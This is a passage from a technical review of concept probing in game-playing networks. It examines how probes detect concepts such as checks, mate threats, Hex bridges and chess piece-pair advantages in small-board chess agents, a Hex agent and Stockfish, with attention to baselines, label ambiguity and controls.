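Generating millions of games requires a fast simulator. Hammersborg and Strümke wrote theirs mainly in Python and represented the board as bitboards, which are whole numbers with one binary digit per square. For example, one bitboard can mark the squares that White attacks and another the square of Black's king. A single AND operation on the two shows whether Black is in check. The simulator also compiles some of its code for speed and plays independent games in parallel. The concept functions can directly access what it computes during play.

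The simulator is also exact, because a chess program that follows the rules is the real environment. Every position is reachable by legal moves. This partly supports the remark in the paper that unrepresentative data was not a problem in this case. However, exact rules do not ensure that positions occur as often as they would in the agent's own games.

### What the two agents represented

On the 4 × 5 board, material advantage was the first concept the probes could detect. Threats to the opponent's queen followed after about 30 training iterations and "has_mate_threat" after about 50. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that a weak agent learns mostly from accidental checkmates, which are more likely for the player with more pieces. A queen usually controls more squares than any other piece, so threatening the opponent's queen would be useful for similar reasons.

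The score for "in check" stayed low throughout training, which surprised the researchers because a player in check has few legal moves. They think this is probably because the ratio of legal to illegal moves is smaller on the 4 × 5 board, but they do not explain how that would weaken the representation. Another possible reason is that an AlphaZero-style search considers only legal moves, so the agent can respond correctly to a check even if its network represents checks poorly.

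The low score could also mean that the network represents the concept but the probe failed to detect it. Whether a king is in check depends on where the king and its attackers stand relative to each other, and the network may encode this in a way that a sparse weighted sum cannot capture. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, because the probe had 400,000 training positions and each layer has only 4 × 5 × 32 = 640 activations if the layers keep the board's dimensions. A more flexible probe, or positions from the final agent's own games, would help narrow down the cause.

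The 6 × 6 agent's representation of "in check" also started weak, but it kept improving throughout training. The concept was clearest near the output, where it could affect the choice of move, while threats to the queen were clearest in early layers. The two agents differ in board, network size, architecture and amount of training, so the comparison does not show which of these caused their results to differ.

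### Concepts that a probe can detect before training

Two concepts, material advantage and "has_mate_threat", were already detectable in the 6 × 6 network before any training, when its weights were still random. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and its residual connections. A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output:

output = x + F(x)

Each block adds F(x) to its input x, so information about the board can pass through many blocks even if F is random. The layers that keep the board's dimensions are also large enough to hold this information, as each has 6 × 6 × 64 = 2,304 activations. Recording the type, colour and square of every piece takes at most 12 × 36 = 432 numbers.

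This explains material advantage better than it explains mate threats. A linear probe can compute material if the piece positions are preserved, but a mate threat depends on how the pieces are placed relative to each other. Perhaps the probe for mate threats was also using material, since a player who is about to give mate is usually ahead. Choosing negatives with the same material balance as the positives would test this.

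Residual connections can't be the whole explanation either. AlphaZero's larger network also has them, yet McGrath and colleagues found that the material difference became predictable only after training. Their task was harder, because the probe had to predict the size of the difference on a 64-square board, while the small-board probe only had to give a yes-or-no answer.

A trained network's score therefore needs to be compared with its score before training. If the score for a concept rises from 0.5 to 0.8 (invented figures), only the 0.3 increase is evidence of learning. A rise from 0 to 0.6 is stronger evidence, even though the final score is lower. The "in check" result for the 6 × 6 agent is informative because the score started low and rose on the same kind of data. When a concept's starting score is high, the agent may still have learned something, because training may have changed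 how the network represents or uses the concept without making it much easier to detect.

### Several programs under one name

Hammersborg and Strümke add to the uncertainty about "has_mate_threat" by describing it in a third way, as a guaranteed win, in their analysis of the 4 × 5 agent. Each of the three descriptions would need a different program.

| Description | What the program would do |
|---|---|
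| "Checkmate is available" | Try every legal move and return 1 if any gives checkmate |
| The opponent could give mate in one move | Hand the turn to the opponent, then run the same test |
| The player has a guaranteed win | Search ahead until it finds a forced win or rules one out |

The choice of definition affects which games can supply positives. Perfect play on the 4 × 5 board is a draw, so a game without mistakes never reaches a position where the player to move can give mate or force a win. Under the first and third definitions, every positive must therefore follow a mistake, caused by either a weak checkpoint or the noise. Many negatives come from sound play, so the label would correlate with signs of bad play. Positives under the second definition do not require a mistake, because a perfect player can face a mate threat and parry it.

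Under the second definition, handing over the turn when the player is already in check produces an illegal position, so the program needs a special rule for this case. If the rule returns 0, no position can be positive for both "in check" and "has_mate_threat", and a probe for one concept could gain accuracy by detecting the other.

"material_advantage" is also ambiguous. The list of concepts defines it as having more pieces than the opponent, but the figure captions describe it as a significant material advantage. A player with a king and queen against a king and two pawns has fewer pieces but far more material.

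Small details of a program can also change a label. lczerolens, a Python library for studying Leela Chess Zero, has a "HasThreat" concept that checks whether an enemy piece attacks a given type of piece. The check uses a chess library's standard attack test, which counts pinned pieces as attackers. Suppose a knight attacks a queen but can't move without exposing its own king. "HasThreat" would return 1, but a function that tests whether the queen can be captured would return 0 if no other piece could take it. A comment in the lczerolens code describes the class as a material concept, although it tests for attacks.

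The scoring formula printed in the 2022 paper also has a sign error, so it gives a perfect probe −1 instead of 1. The version in Hammersborg and Strümke's 2024 article corrects the sign but omits the absolute value around each error. False positives and false negatives therefore cancel out, and a probe that was always wrong would score 1 on balanced data.

### Balanced data and real frequencies

Balancing makes scores easy to compare, but a high score on balanced data can be misleading about how a probe would perform in real use. Suppose a probe detects 95% of positives and gives a false alarm on 5% of negatives. Its accuracy on balanced data is 95% and its corrected score is 0.9. If the concept holds in a share π of real states, and the probe has hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, the share of its alarms that are correct is

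πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

With π = 1%, 100,000 states contain 1,000 positives and 99,000 negatives. The probe finds 950 of the positives and raises 4,950 false alarms, so 950 of its 5,900 alarms, or 16%, are correct. If the concept held in 10% of states, 68% of alarms would be correct. For 90% of alarms to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

This matters to anyone using the probe as a monitor, but it does not undermine the conclusion that the activations contain information about the concept, because changing only the base rate leaves h and f the same. Anyone who knows the real base rate can put it into the formula. Hammersborg and Strümke do not report the base rates in their games, although the games must have contained positions of both classes.

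The formula can't correct for a change in the kinds of positives and negatives that appear. Suppose the probe for "in check" gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet positions and 41% of near misses, where a rook or queen is in line with the king but another piece blocks it. If near misses make up 10% of the negatives in the dataset, the overall false-alarm rate is 5%, as before. If they make up 30% of the negatives in the agent's own games, the rate there is 13%. The probe's corrected score falls from 0.90 to 0.82, and at a base rate of 1% only 7% of its alarms are correct.

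Noise and old checkpoints can change this mix of quiet positions and near misses, and collecting more positions from the same source will not restore it. A researcher could run the final agent without noise, measure how common near misses are, and sample the negatives to match. Reporting the false-alarm rate separately for quiet positions and near misses would also let anyone with a different mix calculate the overall rate.

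### Looking at what the probe responds to

In a follow-up on the same 6 × 6 agent, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Concept backpropagation*, looked for small changes to a position that would raise a probe's output. For a position s, they search for a changed position s′ that minimises

λ₁ |P(L(s′)) − o| + λ₂ dist(s, s′)

Here L(s′) stands for the layer's activations, P for the probe, and o for the desired output. The distance is the number of pieces added and removed, plus a penalty from a second network trained to recognise illegal positions. If the probe has learned the intended concept, the changes should involve only pieces relevant to that concept.

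Hammersborg and Strümke tried this on a probe for threats to a queen, although the text and the figure caption disagree about whose queen it is. Most of the changed positions contained the threat, but many also had unrelated pieces added or removed. In one, a white rook and a black knight had disappeared. They strongly suspect that this is because chess pieces can only be present or absent, which makes the search difficult. Another possible explanation is that the probe learned that queens are more often under threat when certain other pieces are missing. Making only the unrelated changes would distinguish the two explanations. If the probe's output rose while the concept function still returned 0, the probe would be responding to something other than the threat.

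They found a clearer case of this in a small network trained on housing data. They probed it for the number of bedrooms per occupant, but increasing the probe's output often increased the total number of rooms too. They point out that an ordinary probe score would not show such a confounder.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues instead measured how closely the weights of each ordinary image probe aligned with those of its counterpart trained without the object, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets.

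### Full-size chess and Go

For full-size chess, Hammersborg and Strümke used twelve checkpoints from T30, a family of Leela networks with AlphaZero's architecture. The networks trained on self-play games that volunteers' computers had generated. "In check" was the first concept to become strongly represented, followed by threats to either queen. This contrasts sharply with the 4 × 5 agent and makes it unlikely that checks are simply too hard for this kind of probe to detect.

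It is less clear how much of the contrast comes from the data, because the main text of the 2024 article does not give the source of the positions used for probing. In a separate experiment, a second network learned to hide as many pieces as possible from a chess network without changing its moves too much. The article says this experiment used 2,051,512 high-level human games from the Lichess Elite Database, and Lichess puzzles for some of the tests.

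The hiding experiment shows how a network can rely on regularities in an archive. In one puzzle, the king about to be mated had little importance, even though the solution depends on it. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that the king and rook stood in a very common arrangement, so the network could infer the king's square from the other pieces. When they moved the king to a less common square, its importance rose considerably.

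Erik Storås Sommer's 2024 thesis, *From Static to Dynamic Concept Detection in Sequential Decision-Making*, uses self-play to study concepts that unfold over several moves of Go. It compares good and bad branches of the agent's search tree. Branches from the same position start with identical stones, so they differ less in game phase and playing strength than positions from separate games. Sommer found that the network had acquired both single-position and multi-move concepts. He then used concepts to shape the agent's reward. Rewards based on concept functions improved its learning, but a trained network that identified the concepts inaccurately made the reward worse.

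## Boards built from templates: Hex

To study an agent that plays Hex, Lovering and colleagues built boards from scratch instead of taking positions from archives or self-play. They put a known pattern of stones on an empty board and added random stones around it. Because they decided which boards got the pattern, they knew each label before the board was finished.

Hex is a game for two players on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, 9 × 9 in this study. The players take turns placing a stone on an empty cell, and stones never move or leave the board. Black wins by linking the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain, White by linking left and right. The game can't end in a draw, and with perfect play Black, who moves first, always wins. Jones trained the agents entirely by self-play, using AlphaZero's method, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). The agent used for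 the main results has eight layers of 512 neurons and searches 64 nodes per move. As Black, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to this size.

### The bridge as a program

A player who extends a chain one touching stone at a time is easy to block. Experienced players therefore rely on templates, which are patterns that guarantee a connection even though some cells are still empty. The smallest is the bridge. Number the rows from the top and the columns from the left, and let each row start half a cell further right than the row above. A function for Black's bridges is then

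c(s) = 1 if, for some r and c, Black has stones on (r, c) and (r+1, c+1) while (r, c+1) and (r+1, c) are empty, and 0 otherwise

The two stones don't touch, but each of the two empty cells touches both. If White plays in one, Black plays in the other and connects the stones.

This function finds bridges in only one direction. Black stones on (r, c) and (r+2, c−1), or on (r, c) and (r+1, c−2), also form a bridge if the two cells between them are empty. A 9 × 9 board has 64 possible positions for a bridge in the first direction and 56 in each of the other two, so the function would miss 112 of the 176. Lovering and colleagues describe moving their templates across the board but do not mention rotating them.

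The nine concepts come from guides for Hex players. Four are ways to connect stones in the interior of the board: the bridge and three larger templates, the crescent, the trapezoid and the span. A fifth covers connections from a stone to an edge. Two more concern ladders, in which one player runs along an edge while the other blocks each step, and the last two concern cells that are not worth filling.

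### How the generator works

For a positive example of a bridge, the generator might put black stones on (4, 4) and (5, 5), then add white stones on random cells, say (2, 7) and (8, 3). A matching negative has the same number of stones of each colour, but the two black ones go on random cells, say (1, 6) and (7, 2). Lovering and colleagues made 2,500 boards for each concept, with about 2,000 for training the probe and 500 for testing it, according to their supplement. That is far fewer than the half-million positions per concept in the small-board chess study, but each layer here has only 512 activations.

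If the negatives were random boards without the two extra black stones, a probe could score perfectly by counting stones. Matching the number of stones removes this cue, but moving the stones at random changes more than whether they form a bridge.

Stones in a bridge lie on the edge of the board less often than randomly placed stones. A bridge in the first direction has both stones off the edge in 36 of its 64 placements, or 56%, compared with 36% for two stones on random cells. A probe that predicts "bridge" whenever neither black stone is on the edge would therefore get a corrected score of 0.56 − 0.36 = 0.20.

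Closeness is a much stronger cue. The stones of a bridge are always two steps apart, while only 17% of random pairs (559 of the 3,240 possible) are within two steps. A probe that detects only whether two black stones are that close would get a corrected score of 1 − 0.17 = 0.83, even though it doesn't test whether the cells between them are empty.

Near misses would be better negatives. For example, two black stones could stand in the bridge formation with a white stone in one of the gaps, or in a straight line with one empty cell between them. A probe that detects only closeness would misclassify both as bridges.

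### Broken and accidental bridges

The chess studies labelled each position by running a concept function on it. In the Hex study, the label came from how the generator built the board, so random stones could make the label wrong.

Randomly placed white stones may land in one or both of a bridge's two gaps. This happens to about 5% of bridges when there are two white stones on the board, and more often on fuller boards, reaching 21% when each player has eight stones.

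Scattering can also create a bridge by accident. Of the 3,240 possible pairs of cells, 176 are in bridge formation, so about 5% of the negatives will contain a bridge, minus a few where a white stone blocks it. If each board has two stones of each colour, a perfect bridge detector would find a bridge in 95% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. Its corrected score would be 0.90, with the missing 0.10 due to wrong labels rather than the network.

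A simple fix is to run the concept function on every finished board and discard those where its result disagrees with the label. Neither the paper nor the supplement describes such a check. The code is public, so anyone who regenerates the boards could add one and count how many boards it removes.

The supplement describes a deliberate version of the first accident. Lovering and colleagues generated boards under several conditions, including one called "intrusion", presumably with an enemy stone already inside the template. They report that only connecting the template to the edges of the board significantly changed the results. This suggests that broken bridges did little to lower the scores, but it may also mean that the probes respond to the arrangement of the black stones and not to the gaps.

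Whether an intruded bridge should count as a positive depends on whose turn it is. Black can save the connection by filling the other gap if Black moves next, but otherwise White can cut it. A function for guaranteed connections therefore needs an input for whose turn it is, while a function for the bridge pattern does not. Testing the probe on intruded boards with White to move would show whether its output drops when the connection is no longer safe.

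### Scrambling the board

To find out how much of a probe's accuracy came from easier cues, Lovering and colleagues scrambled the boards. They moved the contents of every cell to another cell, using one random rearrangement for all boards. The contents of (4, 4) might always go to (9, 2), for example, and those of (5, 5) to (1, 7). They ran the agent's network on the scrambled boards and trained a second set of probes on the resulting activations, with the original labels. The measure they report is

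selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on scrambled boards

The idea comes from Hewitt and Liang, who gave words meaningless tags. Here the labels stay the same, but the cells of the boards are rearranged. This loses no information, because anyone who knows where each cell went could restore the original boards. However, neighbouring cells are no longer neighbours, so the stones of a bridge usually end up in unrelated places.

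On the raw board, scrambling should make no difference to a linear probe, because the probe has a weight for each cell and the weights can be rearranged to match the scrambled cells. The same applies, on average, to an untrained copy of this network, because its design does not specify which cells touch. Selectivity above zero should therefore result from training. This would not hold for AlphaZero's chess network, whose first layer combines neighbouring squares even before training.

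The Hex network had to learn the layout of the board from play. Lovering and colleagues checked whether it had by comparing the first layer's weights for different cells. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board.

Scrambling preserves the number of stones and any cue based on particular cells. If positives avoid the edge, the scrambled positives avoid the cells the edge was moved to, and a probe can learn which cells those are. It can also memorise individual placements. If half of the 2,500 boards are positives and all the bridges run in one direction, each of the 64 placements occurs about 20 times, spread over the training and test sets. Memorising them would raise the probe's score on both the real and the scrambled boards, and selectivity subtracts that gain.

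Ladders show why the subtraction matters. The study's two ladder concepts are the bottleneck, where the defender holds the attacker off, and the escape, where the attacker already has a stone further along and breaks through. The probes detected both easily. Lovering and colleagues suggest this is because ladders run along the edge and have fewer possible configurations. If so, a probe can recognise them from which cells are occupied, and the same cue raises accuracy on the scrambled boards. For example, if scrambled boards gave 90% accuracy, selectivity could not exceed 10 percentage points, however well the network represented ladders. Low selectivity for such a concept means these boards are a poor test of it.

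The control can't detect the closeness cue, because scrambling destroys closeness along with the bridge. If the network represented only which black stones are near each other, the probe would still do well on real boards and badly on scrambled ones, so selectivity would be high. Ruling this out would require the near misses described above.

### Boards one move from a win

Lovering and colleagues call the boards described so far long-term, because using the template does not win the game immediately. For a short-term version, they connected the template to the edges of the board, so using it is enough to win. They tested the four interior templates in both versions, the cells not worth filling only in the long-term one, and the edge and ladder concepts only in the short-term one.

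The network represented both short-term and long-term concepts, with slightly higher selectivity for the short-term ones. Probes for long-term concepts were most accurate in the middle layers, and probes for short-term concepts were most accurate in the final layers. Lovering and colleagues regard this as one of their main findings and compare it with language models, in which grammatical information tends to peak in the middle layers.

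The short-term result may also be explained by how the boards were built. In the connected boards for the interior templates, the template's owner is about to win. Scattering the template's stones usually destroys that win, so the label correlates with the likely result of the game. The network has to predict that result, and presumably computes much of the prediction in its last layers. A probe that detects only "Black is winning" would therefore also do best there. Scrambling does not reveal this, because it breaks the winning chain along with the template. Negatives in which Black wins through a different template would separate the two explanations, because a probe for the bridge would then have to distinguish it from an equally decisive trapezoid.

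### Making the agent use the concept

A network can represent a concept without using it, so Lovering and colleagues also tested the agent's moves. For each concept, they built 100 boards and repeated the test with three random seeds. They placed the template at random and connected it to its owner's edges. They then gave the opponent a chain that would win if the owner failed to respond, and added the fewest random stones needed for a legal position. In the bridge test, White plays in one gap and Black must play in the other or lose the game.

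They forced the issue because the agent often delays a win. In one position from self-play, Black had three bridges and was certain to win, yet Black took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. The training objective explains why:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's prediction of it, and πₐ and pₐ are the probabilities that the search and the network, respectively, give to move a. The last term penalises large weights. The loss does not reward quick wins. On boards without the forcing chain, the agent passed less often, probably because it took a longer route and not because it overlooked the template.

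By the end of training the agent used all the positive concepts (the interior templates, edge connections and ladders) to win. Its moves started to improve about halfway through training, before the probes' accuracy did, except on the ladder concepts, which the probes detected easily. The full agent, with its search, also began to pass the tests before the network did alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a concept first and the network learns it later. The second term of the loss supports this account because it pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's.

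But an agent may be able to pass the simplest of these tests by search, without the concept. After White plays in the gap, Black's correct reply completes the chain and ends the game, so a search that tries this move finds the win. If each side has about eight stones, 65 cells are empty, and the search has 64 nodes. Trying moves can't fully explain the results, since the passing rate rose only partway through training. Still, an early pass in the bridge test could reflect one step of look-ahead, with no general idea of a bridge. Larger templates take more moves to complete and are harder to solve this way.

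In the Hex study, "halfway through training" appears to mean halfway through the checkpoints, which Jones saved at exponentially growing intervals of computation. If each checkpoint took twice as much computation as the one before (an invented ratio), the tenth of 20 would come after about a thousandth of the total. The order of events would stay the same, but behaviour and representation might both have started to improve very early in the run.

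### Wasted moves on dead cells

The agent did worse on the two negative concepts, dead cells and captured cells, which are places a player should not move. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whichever colour fills it. A captured cell is one that a player can make dead by answering the opponent's move. These concepts had no winning reply to test, so Lovering and colleagues let the agent play the game out against itself and counted a failure if it filled one of these cells. At the end of training it still did so in about 25% of tests.

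This figure probably makes the agent look worse than it is. The test covers the whole rest of the game, so small chances of a wasted move add up. If a continuation lasts 20 moves, a 1.4% chance on each move gives a failure rate of about 25%. A wasted move also doesn't affect the result when the game is already decided, and Lovering and colleagues say that such moves are not necessarily mistakes. A failure on a forced bridge board is much clearer evidence, because the agent loses a game it could have won.

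A more direct test, based on the definition of a dead cell, would be to fill the cell with a black stone, then with a white one, and compare the network's predicted results, which should be equal. However, one of the two boards would have an illegal balance of stones, so even this test would use a position slightly unlike those in the network's training.

The behavioural tests add evidence that the agent uses the concepts, but their boards are as artificial as the ones for the probes. The tests also resemble each other, and Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could treat every positive test as "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain". They reply that the agent's results differed somewhat between concepts and that it would still have to use the template to interrupt the chain. This is reasonable for the larger templates, but the bridge test requires very little of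 the agent because one move wins immediately.

They did not test whether the agent's mistakes occur on the boards where the probe fails. Such an overlap would be better evidence than two curves that rise at around the same time, but it would still not prove that the agent uses the activations the probe reads.

### Are human games any closer?

Many of the generated boards would probably never come up in the agent's own games, but that alone is no reason to dismiss them. The ChessBase positions used to probe AlphaZero did not come from its own games either.

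The difference in degree is large, though. Grandmasters play to win under the same rules as AlphaZero, and the two share many openings and tactics. A board with a bridge and a few random white stones does not come from a game. It is usually legal, because in Hex stones never leave the board and players can reach any arrangement with the right number of stones and no finished chain, but two strong players would hardly ever reach it.

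Unfamiliar boards are no reason to doubt the Hex probes that succeeded, just as they are no reason to doubt AlphaZero's high scores on human games. False detection is a more serious risk, and the comparison with human games does not reduce it. The risk arises when positives and negatives differ in something other than the concept, which can happen whether or not the boards look natural.

Random boards also avoid two correlations found in archived and self-play games: bridges tend to appear when someone is playing well, and the number of stones shows how far the game has gone. A researcher who constructs boards can vary only the gap cells, whereas an archive may not contain a suitable pair of positions. Lovering and colleagues used this control mainly to match the number of stones.

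### A comparison with self-play boards

Testing the probes on positions from the agent's own games would show how far the results carry over, but the label would have to change first. Strong players routinely build bridges, so most middlegame positions probably contain at least one, and a function that looks for a bridge anywhere on the board would label few positions negative. A better label would specify a location, such as whether Black has a bridge between (4, 4) and (5, 5). Positions with black stones on both cells and a white stone in one gap would then be natural near misses.

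The researcher would train one probe on template boards and another on self-play boards, using the same label, and test both on new self-play games. Both test classes would need the same mix of stone counts.

| Template-trained probe | Self-play-trained probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The template boards were representative enough for this concept |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The first probe learned an artefact, or the network encodes bridges differently on artificial boards |
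| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The network does not represent bridges in its own games in a form that a linear probe can read |

The second outcome would call for testing the self-play probe on template boards whose negatives include near misses. If the probe did well, the network would be encoding bridges in the same way on both kinds of board, and the problem would be the template probe's training data. If it failed, the network would probably be encoding them differently.

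All of this would take little computation. The agents are public, Jones could train one to play almost perfectly on a 9 × 9 board in about three hours on a single graphics card, and the whole Hex study took about 24 hours on that kind of hardware.

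## Networks trained without a concept: Stockfish

The controls in the chess and Hex studies help explain where a probe's score comes from, but none of them is a skilled network that was never trained on an example of the concept. An untrained network has had no examples, but it hasn't learned anything else about the game either. For a better comparison, Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), deleted every position where a chosen concept held from a set of training data, trained strong chess networks on the rest, and then probed these networks for the missing concept.

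Pálsson and Björnsson worked with Stockfish, whose version 8 supplied some of the labels for AlphaZero. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network, which immediately made it 80 points stronger on the Elo chess rating scale. Its developers train this network on recorded positions rather than through its own self-play, so it is part of a game-playing agent but not a product of reinforcement learning in the way AlphaZero's network is. They used version 15.1 and trained on positions generated by Leela Chess Zero, which learns by self-play.

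### A concept function as a filter

In the earlier studies, a concept function labelled positions for a probe. Here it also filters the positions the network trains on. The training program runs c(s) on each recorded position, discards the position if the result is 1, and keeps drawing until it has a full batch of 16,384. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) describes this as a small change to Stockfish's training code, which already had a function for skipping unwanted positions. Pálsson extended that function to detect the concepts. Every batch stayed the same size, so the modified networks could not be weaker merely from training on fewer examples. Each network took about 12 hours to train on one graphics card.

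The filter limits the choice of concepts because filtering out a common one would remove too much of the data. Pálsson and Björnsson kept the share removed below 14% in the worst case. The concept also has to be able to end during a game. "White has lost the right to castle", for example, stays true once it becomes true, so filtering it out would delete nearly every endgame. A bishop-pair advantage can disappear with the next capture, and the positions after that stay in the data. The researchers also checked that all phases of the game were still well represented.

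The researchers chose six concepts, only some of which chess books describe as important. The researchers invented the one about dark squares and expected it to be irrelevant.

| Concept | True if | Score against the regular network | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | Only one player has a queen | 45.51% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop-pair advantage | Only one player has two bishops | 46.91% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
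| Rook-pair advantage | Only one player has two rooks | 48.33% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight-pair advantage | Only one player has two knights | 48.57% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | Each player has one bishop, on different colours | 49.04% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.74% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

To measure each concept's importance, Pálsson and Björnsson had each modified network play 9,000 games against the regular one, 3,000 at each of three search depths. If s is the modified network's score, the standard formula for the rating difference is

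Elo loss = 400 × log₁₀((1 − s) / s)

For the bishop pair, s = 0.4691 gives about 21.5, close to the reported figure. The loss for the dark-square pawns is not significant, and neither is the difference between the rook pair and the knight pair.

### What the filter leaves in

A loss of 31.6 points is surprisingly small for a network that never saw a position where only one player had a queen. One reason is that the filter deletes individual positions, not whole games, so the data still includes positions just before the loss of a queen and positions with two queens against one. If the recorded evaluations reflect what is about to happen, the network can learn from them that a queen is valuable. Stockfish's search can also make up for some errors in the evaluation by looking many moves ahead.

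Pálsson and Björnsson checked what each network had learned by fitting a simple formula to its evaluations f(s):

f(s) ≈ w_P ΔP + w_N ΔN + w_B ΔB + w_R ΔR + w_Q ΔQ

Here ΔP is the difference in pawns between the two players, and the other Δ terms are the differences in knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing w_Q by w_P gives the value of a queen in pawns. The network trained without queen advantages valued a queen about half a pawn lower than the regular network. The network trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without knight-pair advantages overvalued the second knight.

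One would expect these errors if a network guesses the value of a second piece from the value of the first. Two bishops complement each other because they cover squares of different colours, so the guess is too low, while two knights gain less together. The results also suggest that the filter had a specific effect and did not just damage the network. However, "trained without a concept" only means "trained without positions in which the concept holds", and the network still learned about the pieces that make up the concept.

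### Probing both versions

Pálsson and Björnsson probed the regular network, the modified ones and an untrained one, using one million positions from human games on Lichess. They used three kinds of probe on each network: a linear probe, a set of decision trees, and a small neural network with two hidden layers.

The probes used activations from the network's second layer, as a compromise. After only one layer, information from the input would still be easy to recover, whatever the network had learned. Further on, Stockfish's network splits into eight separate paths and picks one according to the number of pieces on the board, so a probe there would have to handle each path separately.

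Probe accuracy fell noticeably for queen and bishop-pair advantages in the networks trained without them, but stayed about the same for the less important concepts. A network trained without knight-pair advantages had no training positions where computing one would have been useful. Much of the probe's score for that concept must therefore come from other information, probably the number of knights on each side, which any chess network needs.

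This is a false detection if the claim is that the network treats a knight-pair advantage as a unit, but a correct one if the claim is only that the activations contain enough information to work out the advantage. The regular network's score alone is not enough to distinguish these claims.

How much of the concept a probe can compute itself depends on the probe's type. Let a be 1 if White has two knights and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for Black. The concept holds if exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe given only a and b would compute ua + vb + k and report the concept as present if the result was positive. To be correct when exactly one player has two knights, it needs u + k > 0 and v + k > 0, so u + v + 2k > 0. To be correct when neither or both do, it needs k ≤ 0 and u + v + k ≤ 0, so u + v + 2k ≤ 0. These requirements contradict each other, so the linear probe needs activations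 that already combine information about the two sides. The decision trees and the neural probe can combine it themselves.

The high accuracy in the modified networks could also come from probes detecting unfamiliar positions. When a network is trained without knight-pair advantages, every positive example in the probe dataset is a kind of position it never trained on. If such positions produce unusual activations, a probe could score well without using any information about knights. Pálsson and Björnsson do not test this possibility. One test would be to include negative examples that are unfamiliar for a different reason.

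### Does accuracy predict importance?

Probe accuracy does not reliably show which concepts matter most to a network. In the regular network, the bishop-pair and knight-pair advantages had nearly the same probe accuracy, but removing the bishop-pair concept lowered the network's rating by twice as many Elo points as removing the knight-pair concept. Jiao and colleagues found a larger gap between how well probes could read concepts and how the network used them in Maia-2. Probes read its concepts about equally well at every rating setting, but its share of best moves rose from 14% below 1200 to 89% at 1800–1999 on positions selected because its play improved with the rating.

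Pálsson and Björnsson calculated the correlation between each of three measures and the Elo losses across the six concepts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line.

| Probe | Accuracy in the regular network | Regular minus modified network | Regular minus untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
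| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The drop in accuracy after removing a concept predicts the concept's importance better than accuracy alone does, whichever probe is used. Measuring the drop also makes powerful probes less of a problem, because a probe that computes the concept itself will do so for both networks, and much of its own contribution cancels out. This may be why the neural probe did best here, although researchers generally prefer linear ones.

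With only six concepts, though, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. None of the correlations for raw accuracy do, and the linear probe's 0.83 only just does. Pálsson and Björnsson also tried to predict each concept's Elo loss from the other five. Predictions from the linear probe's raw accuracy were off by 9.6 points on average, only slightly better than the 10.2 from guessing the average loss of the other five concepts. Using the difference between the regular and modified networks reduced the error to 5.7 with the linear probe and 3.7 with the neural one.

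Part of the higher correlation could come from the study's design, because the Elo loss and the drop in accuracy both depend on the same retrained network. Anything else that changed in that network could affect both. For example, filtering out a more frequent concept changes more of the training data. The researchers plot how often each concept occurs but do not adjust for it.

Subtracting the untrained network's accuracy made the correlation slightly worse for all three probes, and Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that this baseline did not help in their case. They tested it as a way to predict a concept's importance, which is not its usual purpose. How easily a probe can recover a concept from random layers has little to do with whether the concept helps to win games. The baseline is still useful for judging whether the network learned anything, as with the small-board agents.

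### A missed detection with a known answer

Pálsson and Björnsson also tested the probes on an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Theirs compressed a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and reconstructed it almost perfectly. They could therefore tell what information was present in the 32 numbers, because anything in the reconstructed position must have passed through them.

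The probes tested for two simple concepts, whether White has a queen and whether a white queen stands on its starting square. During training, the linear probe's accuracy on the 32 numbers rose, levelled off and then fell. Over the same period, accuracy on the rebuilt position was still rising or had reached 100%. The linear probe was therefore missing information that the 32 numbers contained. The neural probe's accuracy followed accuracy on the rebuilt position much more closely. This supports the suspicion that the probe caused some of AlphaZero's low scores for pawn concepts. The problem may be less severe in AlphaZero, though, because its network compresses far less than an autoencoder does.

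### Where removal stops being practical

Removing one concept can also remove others. Positions in which only one player has a queen are often lopsided in other ways, such as a queen against two rooks, and the modified network also loses what it would have learned from those imbalances. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that some of the Elo loss may therefore come from losing correlated concepts. They also describe one modified network per concept, and their error bars for accuracy come from splitting the probe data, not from repeated training. Training the regular network again from a different random start would show how much accuracy and playing strength vary when no concept is missing.

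Many networks take too much compute to retrain even once. One alternative is to erase the concept from the trained network's activations. In earlier work that Pálsson and Björnsson cite, erasure did not fully remove concepts and sometimes destroyed other useful features, because the probe guiding it also relied on features other than the concept.

Removing a concept is harder when an agent learns by self-play. A filter could keep certain positions out of its training batches, but its search would still reach them. Its errors in those positions would change how it plays, and so which positions it trains on next. The agents trained with and without the concept would then differ in their target distributions as well as in the missing concept. Stockfish avoids this problem because its training data is fixed.

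All the probe results also use positions from one source, human games on Lichess. Stockfish uses the network to evaluate positions at the ends of the lines it searches, and many of those lines contain moves that no good player would make. The experiment varied the network but kept the probe positions the same, so it can't show whether the scores depend on those positions.

### The same network with different probe data

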